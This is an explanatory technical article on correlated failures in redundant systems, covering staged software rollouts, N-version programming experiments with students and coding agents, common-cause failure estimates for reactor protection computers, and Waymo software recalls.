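CrowdStrike had corrected the mismatch and added several missing checks by the time it published its analysis on 6 August 2024. The tool that compiles the sensor now compares the number of fields with the number of values, and it found no mismatch in any other template. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it. Tests must put a specific criterion in every field, and the company tests each new rule separately instead of relying on the first test of its template. The validation program accepts only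 wildcards in field 21, and a more general check was due by 19 August.

These measures should prevent a repeat of this crash, and CrowdStrike claims that the same scenario can no longer occur. They offer less protection against kinds of fault that nobody has thought to check for. The company's remaining change, releasing new rules in stages, does not depend on knowing the fault in advance. The rules now go first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, which CrowdStrike calls rings. After each stage, staff collect data from the machines for a while before continuing or rolling the update back. Customers also gained some control over when and where they receive new rules.

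### Staged rollout as a deliberate comparison

A staged rollout releases an update to a small part of a fleet first. Engineers can then compare the updated units with otherwise identical units still running the old version.

Suppose a fault affects each updated unit with probability *p*. The chance that none of *n* early units shows it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

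1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The CrowdStrike fault should have crashed nearly every running Windows machine that received the file. Even if *p*, the probability of a crash on each machine, had been only 0.5, ten early machines would have revealed the fault with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, an early group of 1,000 would reveal it with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, and CrowdStrike would need about 3,000 machines to reach 95%. This is the 3/*T* rule in another form, because *n*, the number of machines needed for 95%, is about 3/*p*.

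The formula assumes that the early units resemble the rest. Ten Macs, or ten Windows machines with an older sensor, would not have crashed during the July update. It also assumes that one failure is enough to raise suspicion. That is reasonable if a whole test group goes offline within minutes, but some computers crash every day for other reasons. If one in 1,000 normally crashes each day and an update doubles that rate, an early group of 1,000 would average two crashes a day instead of one, and two or more would occur on about a quarter of ordinary days anyway. A group of 10,000 would average 20 crashes instead of 10, and 20 or more would occur on only about one ordinary day in 300.

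The main drawback of releasing updates in rings is delay. CrowdStrike designed its rules to counter new attacks quickly, and machines in the last ring go without a new rule while staff watch the earlier rings. For the July update, a short wait would have been enough to reveal the fault. If the first ring had contained 1% of the affected machines and staff had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

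Even trying a few drives for a year before buying the rest would not have exposed the counter faults. The *p* in the formula is the probability that the fault appears during the waiting period, and for a new HPE drive it is zero for any wait shorter than 32,768 hours. With *p* at zero, the chance of detection is 1 − 1^*n* = 0, however many drives are in the early group.

### Which clock the failures follow

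These faults look different depending on whether an analyst plots the failures by date or by hours of operation. Suppose an operator installs 10,000 drives in 20 monthly batches of 500. If none gets the new firmware, 500 fail every month for 20 months. Plotted by date, this looks like a bad product with a fairly steady failure rate, but all 10,000 failures occur at the same number of operating hours. In the Hacker News discussion, one user remembered a group of servers failing in roughly the order in which staff had first switched them on.

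| Fault | Failures line up by | What resets the clock |
|---|---|---|
| HPE drives | total hours of operation | nothing; new firmware removes the limit |
| Boeing 787 control units | time since the last power-up | switching the power off |
| CrowdStrike update | time since the file arrived | nothing; withdrawal stops new cases |

To make these plots, an analyst needs each unit's operating hours, last restart time and update times. If the records contain only failure dates, a counter fault in a fleet of mixed ages is easy to mistake for ordinary wear.

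Mixing drives of different ages can also limit the damage. When the first 500 drives fail, the operator has about a month to install new firmware on the other 9,500 before the next batch reaches the limit. An operator can also build each array from different batches, so that its drives reach the limit weeks apart and each rebuild has time to finish. Mixing ages would not have helped against the CrowdStrike update, which crashed old and new computers on the same morning.

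One Hacker News commenter recommended staggering drives by mixing manufacturers, batches, firmware versions and power-on times, but admitted that this adds many variables when something else goes wrong. Staggering also only spreads the failures out, because every drive still fails at its limit unless someone updates its firmware. The new firmware could also contain a fault, but a drive at 32,000 hours has 32 days left, which is enough time to try the update on a few drives first, preferably in different arrays.

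On the 787, starting the control units on different days would have kept them from shutting down together. The FAA instead ordered airlines to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. This resets all the counters at once, well before they reach the limit. An operator who missed one shutdown would reach 240 days, still under the limit. The restarts were required only until Boeing had new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install it in all six generator control units of every affected aircraft.

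## Independently written programs: testing whether software versions fail together

Every copy of a program contains the same faults, so extra copies protect against hardware failures but not against faults in the program. N-version programming replaces the copies with programs that several teams write separately from one specification. All the programs receive each input, and a voter passes on the majority answer. Designers hope that different programmers will make different mistakes, so that two correct programs can outvote a faulty one.

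The benefit of voting among independently written programs depends on how often they fail on the same input. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a million, and voting cuts the failure rate more than 300-fold. If they all fail on the same inputs, voting does not reduce the failure rate.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

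Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested statistically whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program in Pascal. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 results for each input.

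The students could use any reference book but were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct results. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same tests for every program might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases in an earlier experiment. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of service.

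The programs were reliable, failing on an average of 702 of the million inputs. The worst failed on 9,656, and six did not fail on any.

### The independence test

If program *i* fails on a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs and the programs fail independently, the chances that none, exactly one, or more than one of them fails on a given input are

- *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_N)
- *P*₁ = Σ *P*₀ × *p*ᵢ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢ)
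- *P*_more = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

This is the null model. Over *n* inputs, the expected number on which two or more programs fail is *n* × *P*_more. If the observed number is *K*, the distance between the two in standard deviations is

z = (*K* − *n**P*_more) ÷ √(*n**P*_more(1 − *P*_more))

If the 27 programs failed independently, more than one would be expected to fail on about 126 inputs. The observed number was 1,255, which gives a z of 100.5, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

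Some pairs of programs failed on almost all the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71. If the programs had failed independently, the expected overlap with either Irvine program would have been less than one input.

The students made 45 mistakes in all, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed, but all 37 inputs that made the second program fail also made the first one fail. Knight and Leveson blame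 these mistakes on the students' weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, since the specification was clear on both points.

### Why programs written separately fail together

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programmers working independently on the same problem should still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

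They describe this with a function θ(*x*), now usually called the difficulty function. For an input *x*, it gives the probability that a program drawn at random from all those that might have been written fails on *x*. The probability that two programs both fail then follows in four steps:

1. One randomly drawn program fails on input *x* with probability θ(*x*). The average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, is E[θ], the failure probability of a typical program.
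2. Two teams that work separately amount to two independent draws, so both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)².
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is E[θ²].
4. By the definition of variance, E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Independence predicts only E[θ]². The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause a program to fail with probability 0.1, and the other 99% never do. A typical program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs.

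| Two programs | Probability that both fail | |
|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 0.001² | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Written separately | 0.01 × 0.1² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Identical copies | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |

Writing the programs separately makes a joint failure ten times rarer than with identical copies, but still 100 times more common than it would be if they failed independently. When one program fails, the input is one of the hard ones, so the other program's probability of failing on it is 10% instead of 0.1%.

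When three programs vote, the probability that at least two fail on *x* is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³. In the example this averages 0.00028, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of 3.6. But on an input where more than half of all possible programs fail, voting makes failure more likely. If θ is 0.6, a single program fails 60% of the time and a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises the majority's failure rate further.

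These formulas give the average over all the programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair of programs may have no failures in common.

Knight and Leveson's counts give a rough idea of how large the variance can be. Their 27 programs form 351 pairs, and the average pair failed together on 13 of the million inputs, compared with the 0.36 expected if failures were independent. Few projects write enough programs for such an estimate, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because its parameters are so hard to estimate.

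Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and two programs written by methods A and B both fail with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than independence predicts. This happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method B also has trouble with 1% of inputs, though not necessarily the same ones as method A. If all of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, both programs fail on 1 input in 10,000, as before. If half of them are, both fail on 1 in 20,000, and if only 1% are, both fail on 1 in a million, the same as under independence. With no overlap, the programs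 never fail together. It is hard to know in advance which methods will have trouble with different inputs, and using two universities evidently did not ensure that they would.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run programs and correct its own code. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models between them, and asked each model for a program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations. Each agent received the 1986 specification word for word.

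Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve agents did not deliver the required program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 that passed then ran on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs without failures | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387.44 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
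| Inputs on which two or more fail, expected | about 126 | 115.36 |
| Inputs on which two or more fail, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z | 100.5 | 29.2 |

(Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 programs had failures, which would leave three without. The original table lists 21 with failures and six without.)

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake about circles. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents calculated the circumcircle instead, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but in a nearly flat triangle the circumcircle is much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this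 mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agent systems. Changing the language or the agent system therefore did not make the programs fail on different inputs, which is the kind of diversity Littlewood and Miller describe.

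Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48. Without it, the mean for a single program would be 173. For the rest, the published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs θ would be 18 ÷ 48, or 0.375, and about 31% of the groups would contain at least two of the 18. The means then divide as follows.

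| Source of failures | Mean per single program | Mean per group of three |
|---|---|---|
| The worst program | 218 | about 0 |
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 12 | about 0 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program but only a sixth of those caused by the shared mistake. With the worst program excluded, voting lowers the mean from 173 to about 136.

The same program also distorts the independence test. It fails so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures that independence predicts. Without it, the expected number would be about 31 and the observed number would hardly change, so the remaining programs would fail together about 14 times as often as expected, instead of 3.7 times.

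The experiment is also limited to a single specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it or discussions of it in training. Each configuration produced only one program, and another run would give somewhat different counts. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this explanation fits only part of their own analysis. It fits two conditions that are ambiguous about how to compare angles near a limit, but not the condition about circles, which is difficult rather than ambiguous.

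### Other problems and other models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more specifications in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave twelve language models 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three prompt styles, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests.

For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, the expected overlap is *F*₁*F*₂ ÷ *T*. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests would be expected to share 1.6 failures by chance. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum allowed size.

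This comparison treats all tests of one kind as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, differences in difficulty alone would produce some of the excess, so the excess does not show that the models solve problems in similar ways. Comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models is more informative, because both kinds of pair face the same tests. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while voting among three from different models achieved 44%. Varying the language helped less, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

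Voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% for a single program to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. No combination of models did better than the best model alone, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed the basic tests, and votes that combined it with the next-best partner solved 97%. Most of the twelve models were small or old by the standards of 2026, so the effect could be larger or smaller for the strongest models.

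Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 patterns, but most contained the same mistake: they used only the overall dimensions of a grid when the arrangement of its values mattered. An analyst who looked only at which tests failed would have taken this mistake for many separate faults.

### Is a second program worth its cost?

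Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in 1978, and several of his former students objected to the 1986 result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested independence in their own experiments. A later NASA experiment did test it, using 20 programs and a method close to the one the critics recommended, and its results were also inconsistent with independence.

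They also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote goes wrong only if a majority gives the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. Which definition is right depends on the system. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the crew could land safely without it. In that design, only matching errors are dangerous. A system that has to keep working needs Knight and Leveson's definition. If the only output is yes or no, the two definitions are equivalent, because two wrong answers are always the same.

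Under the stricter definition, voting still helped a good deal. In the 1986 data, the average group of three failed on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for a single program. Had the programs failed independently, the figure for a group would have been about one. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that diversity brings some gain but that experts disagree on how much. The reliability of one particular system is even harder to determine.

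That is a serious problem where the required reliability is too high to test directly. For airliners, regulators usually allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*T* rule, testing would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Much less testing would be needed if two programs could be assumed to fail independently. If each failed in about one hour in 30,000, which 90,000 hours of testing could support, both would fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, because checking it would take as much testing as the assumption was supposed to save.

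The other objection was cost. Three programs cost about three times as much as one, and a company could instead spend that money on testing a single program thoroughly. It is not clear that this would be better, since Knight and Leveson cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra programs much cheaper, which weakens the objection that they cost too much. But somebody still has to run and maintain them. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest single model before paying for several. Cheap programs may be more useful for finding faults than for voting. If 18 of 48 programs disagree with the other 30 on 419 inputs, an engineer who examines one of those inputs will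 soon find the mistake about circles, even without knowing the right answer beforehand. Comparing programs reveals a mistake only if some of them avoid it.

### Two programs with one wrong definition

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a project compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). The project counted the objects whose status, still in orbit or not, differed between the two.

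As a safeguard, two programs calculated every count. One was a Python program that read the catalogue files, and the other ran SPARQL queries on a database built from those files. The project would publish only if their counts matched. Both programs counted 932 disagreements, but the better figure is 220.

Both programs had imported the same list of GCAT status codes for objects no longer in orbit, and both treated every other code as "still in orbit". But a GCAT code identifies the event that ended one phase of an object's flight. GCAT's record for the spacecraft Gemini 8, for example, ends with its docking to another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both catalogues are right, but the programs counted the difference as a contradiction. Docking and similar codes accounted for 500 of the 932 contradictions.

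For any program that uses this list, θ is 1 on the affected objects. E[θ²] therefore equals E[θ], as it does for identical copies, no matter how different the rest of the code is.

Rovai's first correction gave 261, which was also wrong. It treated explosions and collisions as the end of an object, although the main remnant often stays in orbit, as with the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 after their collision in 2009. Somebody found the error by reading GCAT's definitions line by line and then checking the objects' later histories in a file that neither program had used.

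Rovai also asked three Claude models to write a second program to check the original count. Some requests were for an independent check, some forbade sharing code with the original, and some included GCAT's own definitions of the codes. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions supplied. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the original mistake, by stopping and listing the status codes that nobody had classified. The test covers one task and one family of models, and none of the models could look anything up.

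## Reactor protection computers: estimating shared software failure from few records

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature leaves its safe range. US plants originally used analogue electronics for this, and their operators are now replacing some of those electronics with computers. Designers arrange the computers in redundant groups, often four, called divisions, which may all run the same program.

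Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, studied a typical system with four divisions. A later version of their example, modelled on the APR-1400 reactor, works as follows:

1. Each division has its own sensors.
2. Two bistable processors in each division compare the readings with a limit and send a trip signal if a reading crosses it. A trip is an emergency shutdown.
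3. Four logic processors in each division, 16 in all, collect the signals from every division. They call for a trip if at least two divisions do, and one bistable processor is enough to speak for its division.
4. Output modules pass the command to the breakers that release the control rods into the core.

With the vote, two divisions can still trip the reactor if the other two fail, and one faulty division cannot trip it needlessly. The vote does not protect against a fault that stops all four divisions from sending a trip signal.

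Shorthill and colleagues listed the combinations of failures that would prevent a trip. For the protection system alone, they found 13 single points of failure, five in hardware and eight in software, all of them shared failures of identical parts. When they included the plant's other ways of tripping the reactor, which are a separate automatic system and manual controls in two rooms, at least four failures had to coincide.

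### Few failures and no exposure

In 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether plant records could supply failure rates and common-cause parameters for digital equipment. The laboratory published its full report, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), in June 2026. A summary published in July, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), describes two searches.

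| | Reports to the NRC | Industry database |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016–2023 | 1997–2023 |
| Records searched | 1,580 | 2,104 |
| Digital events | 43 | 636 |
| Involving hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Involving software | 20 | 178 |

(In the industry database, 31 events involved both.)

Most of the 636 events had little to do with shutting down a reactor, since 338 of them came from radiation monitors and plant process computers. The cause was unknown for 88.5% of the hardware events and 61% of the software events, which leaves only 69 software events in 27 years with a recorded cause.

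The records also do not consistently include operating hours, numbers of demands, the number of devices in service or even which device failed. Analysts can estimate an alpha factor without operating hours, but they still have to know how many redundant units were present and count the single failures fairly.

An earlier study by Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97 digital events in reports from 2005 to 2015, of which 18 were confirmed or potential common-cause failures. That is nearly a fifth, compared with about 1% for pumps failing to start. But plants report only safety-significant events to the NRC, and a single failed channel may not qualify. The reports therefore probably leave out many single failures, which makes shared failures look more common than they are.

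Liu and colleagues conclude that the records can help analysts decide which failures to include in a risk model but cannot yet support routine reliability estimates. They report no common-cause parameter. They propose a coding guide for digital events, a trial on past events, and better reporting of devices, operating hours and causes.

### Two things called common-cause failure

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of event that engineers call digital common-cause failure. In an internal event, redundant digital channels fail together, for example because all four divisions run the same faulty program. In an external event, a single digital failure disables several pieces of plant equipment, possibly of different types. For example, a failed controller might leave a pump stopped, a valve shut and an operator's display blank.

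The external kind is a dependency, like that of two pumps powered by the same switchboard, and analysts can include it explicitly in the risk model. Ma and colleagues point out that it does not fit the traditional definition of common-cause failure.

A fixed fraction of failures would describe such a dependency badly. In the earlier example, two pumps each failed on 1% of demands, and a beta factor of 0.05 gave a shared failure probability of 5 in 10,000. Suppose all of this comes from one controller that starts both pumps. If the plant buys pumps that fail a tenth as often and the analyst keeps the same beta factor, the calculated shared probability falls to 0.5 in 10,000. But the unchanged controller still fails on 5 demands in 10,000. If the analyst models the controller's failure as a separate event, the shared probability stays at 5 in 10,000, and the valve and the display can be connected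 to the same event.

Digital upgrades can create new dependencies of this kind, because functions that used to have separate equipment may now share a network, a controller or a power supply. An analyst can find these dependencies on the design drawings, but the drawings don't show unknown mistakes in the program, so the analyst still has to estimate internal failures.

### Scoring eight identical processors

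Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, produced such an estimate at Idaho National Laboratory without failure records. For the eight bistable processors, they first put the total probability of a software failure at 1.871 in 10,000 for each processor. They then sorted the processors by what they share. All eight have the same function, hardware, software and manufacturer, and the two in each division also share a location. Each processor therefore belongs to two groups, and each group gets its own beta factor:

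*Q*_total = *Q*_alone + β_division × *Q*_total + β_all × *Q*_total

To find each beta factor, Bao and colleagues graded eight defences against shared failure, from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries a number of points, and the beta factor is the sum of the points divided by 100,000. These are the software grades for the group of all eight processors:

| Defence | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
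| Redundancy and diversity | A | 23,976 |
| Separation | A+ | 10,112 |
| Understanding | A | 7,992 |
| Analysis | D | 45 |
| Human–machine interface | C | 379 |
| Safety culture | E | 7 |
| Control | D | 28 |
| Tests | C | 379 |
| **Total** | | **42,918** |

The beta factor for all eight processors is therefore 0.429, and the first three defences contribute 98% of it. For the two processors in one division, it is 0.568, which is the value the table gives if the separation grade drops from A+ to A and the other grades stay the same.

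| Software failure of a bistable processor | Share | Probability per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| This processor alone | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Both processors in its division | 0.568 | 1.062 |
| All eight processors | 0.429 | 0.803 |
| Total | 1 | 1.871 |

The third row matters most because of the vote. Software failures block a trip only if they disable at least three of the four divisions. Failures confined to one division would coincide in three of them only about 5 times in a trillion demands, while a failure of all eight blocks a trip 8 times in 100,000. Bao and colleagues assign 57% of software failures to single divisions, which makes those failures nearly harmless in their estimate.

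### Which inputs are judgement

None of the software figures comes from counting failures. The figure of 1.871 in 10,000 comes from a model of human errors during development that could leave faults in a program. Bao and colleagues scaled the model's result against existing software of similar design and purpose, assuming that failure probability is proportional to the probability that faults remain.

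Operating experience could hardly check this number. By the 3/*T* rule, a 95% upper bound of 1.871 in 10,000 requires about 16,000 demands without a failure. Liu and colleagues' figures imply about 340 unexpected reactor trips in the United States over eight years. At that rate, 16,000 demands would take nearly 380 years to accumulate, even if every trip tested the same program. Simulated demands are much quicker to run, but they count as evidence only if they resemble real ones.

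The points are also a matter of opinion. They come from a hardware method that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987, in which reliability engineers weighted the defences and the beta factor could not exceed 0.3. Bao and colleagues expected identical programs to share more of their failures, so they raised the maximum to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity and human error. They call this a preliminary solution. For two processors in one division, the published results fit the same eight grades for hardware and software, so the difference between the hardware beta factor of 0.123 and the software beta factor of 0.568 comes entirely from the choice of points.

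The two software beta factors add up to 0.997, which leaves only 0.003 for failures of a single processor. The method does not prevent the sum from exceeding 1. The scoring table has no A+ for separation, and the 10,112 points match the A+ for redundancy. With an A for separation, both beta factors would be 0.568, and shared failures would make up 114% of all failures.

The results for the logic processors are odd too. According to Bao and colleagues, all 16 run the same software and receive the same inputs, so they should nearly always fail together. But they belong to only one software group, with a beta factor of 0.568, and the method counts the remaining 43% of failures as failures of one processor alone. That share is only 0.3% for the bistable processors, although one would expect it to be higher than for the logic processors because the bistable processors' inputs can differ between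 divisions.

For the whole trip system, Bao and colleagues calculate a failure probability of 1.27 in a million, over 95% of it from control rods that stick mechanically. They conclude that shared software failures matter little because the system is redundant and its digital parts are reliable. But the probability that all eight bistable processors fail is 8 in 100,000, about 63 times the total for the system. Redundancy among the processors cannot explain the lower total, because that figure already assumes all of them are lost. Other ways of tripping the reactor must explain it, as in the earlier analysis by Shorthill and colleagues, so the result depends mainly on backups that do not share the program.

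### Do identical programs always fail together?

On the strictest view, all copies of the software fail together whenever the triggering input arrives, because they behave the same way on the same input. Every software failure would then be shared, and the beta factor would be 1.

The case for a lower value is that the divisions do not receive exactly the same input. Each has its own sensors, which give slightly different readings at slightly different moments. The processors' internal states can also differ, as the counters in Boeing 787 control units do when the units are started on different days.

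Small differences between the divisions' sensor readings protect against some software faults but not others. Suppose a program freezes only when a pressure reading is exactly 155.00. One division might read 155.00 while the others read 154.97 or 155.02 and trip normally. If the program instead has the wrong pressure limit, these differences don't help, and all four divisions fail to trip. It is reasonable to give the differences some credit for the first kind of fault and none for the second, but nobody knows beforehand which kind a program contains.

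A third approach avoids estimating the probability of failure. Bao and colleagues describe guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, in which analysts assume that the whole digital system has failed and calculate how much the risk of core damage rises. The result determines how far designers must reduce the risk.

| Assumption | Probability that software disables all eight bistable processors |
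|---|---|
| Scored beta factor of 0.429 | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| Every software failure is shared | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| The system has failed | 1 |

The first two differ by a factor of 2.3, and the second and third by a factor of more than 5,000. The disagreement about how often copies fail together therefore matters much less than whether anyone can estimate the probability that the software fails at all. Bao and colleagues rightly object that assuming the system has failed hides the safety gained by going digital, but their own estimate of that gain relies on the untested figure of 1.871 in 10,000.

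Researchers at the French utility EDF and the University of Lorraine give more credit for partial failures. Deleuze, Brinzei and Villaume (2014), in *Representation des defaillances de cause commune d'un systeme programme de grande taille*, argue that it is very conservative to assume that a shared cause disables every one of several dozen similar components. They use the Atwood model, which has two kinds of shock. A lethal shock, with probability ω, disables all *N* components. A non-lethal shock, with probability μ, disables each component with probability ρ, so the probability of losing all of them is

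*Q*_*N* = ω + μρ^*N*

With ρ at its default of 0.2 and eight components, a non-lethal shock disables all eight only 2.6 times in a million. Total failure therefore depends almost entirely on ω, which by default is 0.5% of a component's failure probability. For the bistable processors' software, these defaults would make the loss of all eight about 86 times less likely than in the Idaho study. Deleuze and colleagues say that the model's assumptions often hold for electronic hardware, but that its parameters are hard to match to observations. The assumption that a shock affects each component independently is doubtful for identical software.

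### What the US regulator asks for

The NRC's 1993 policy on shared digital failures required applicants to assess the system's defence in depth and diversity, meaning its successive layers of protection and the differences between them. Applicants also had to analyse each postulated shared failure for each event in the plant's safety analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of protection.

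According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), most digital systems are too complex and can fail in too many ways to be fully tested. The agency regards identical copies of software in redundant divisions as a potential vulnerability. In its view, traditional design analysis cannot predict the likelihood of a shared failure, although engineers can still analyse the consequences.

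In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners on behalf of the NRC's staff to allow risk-informed alternatives, which could include having no diverse automatic system. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023, and the guidance for reviewers followed a year later. The NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs* presents the risk-informed path as an addition, so applicants can still follow the older one. The draft guidance also covered design measures other than diversity.

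The NRC considers the likelihood of a shared software failure unpredictable by the usual methods, but an applicant can still take a risk-informed path. One way is to assume that the system has failed and assess the plant's risk. If the risk is still low, the applicant does not need to know how likely the failure is. Otherwise, the applicant must defend a probability or add protection.

Even separately written programs can fail together, so adding a diverse system raises the question of how much diversity is enough. The NRC has published a method for scoring diversity, but it warns reviewers in its guidance that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score alone cannot justify a design.

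## Robotaxi fleets: many vehicles running one driving program

Reactor protection computers rarely have to act, so their records contain few failures. A robotaxi fleet runs one program in thousands of cars on public roads every day, so its shared faults leave far more evidence. Waymo, the largest US operator, owns all its driverless cars and knows which software each one runs.

When Waymo decides that a fault in the driving program is a safety defect, it files a recall with NHTSA, the regulator that handled the Takata recalls. Waymo usually fixes the fault with a software update, which it has often installed before it files.

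| Recall filed | Cars | What they did | Incidents listed | Update finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | 2 collisions | 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | 1 collision | 6 June 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | 16 collisions | 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | 12 citations | 17 November 2025 |
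| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flood water | 1 event | Temporary limits only |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 events | 29 June 2026 |

In all six filings, Waymo puts the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100%.

### How Waymo judged that the faults were shared

The 100% comes from configuration records and not from failure rates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a car that hit a wooden pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Four things had to coincide:

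- The map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole stood in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

All 672 cars ran the affected software and map, so any of them could have hit the pole under those conditions. Comparing their collision records would have made only one car look faulty.

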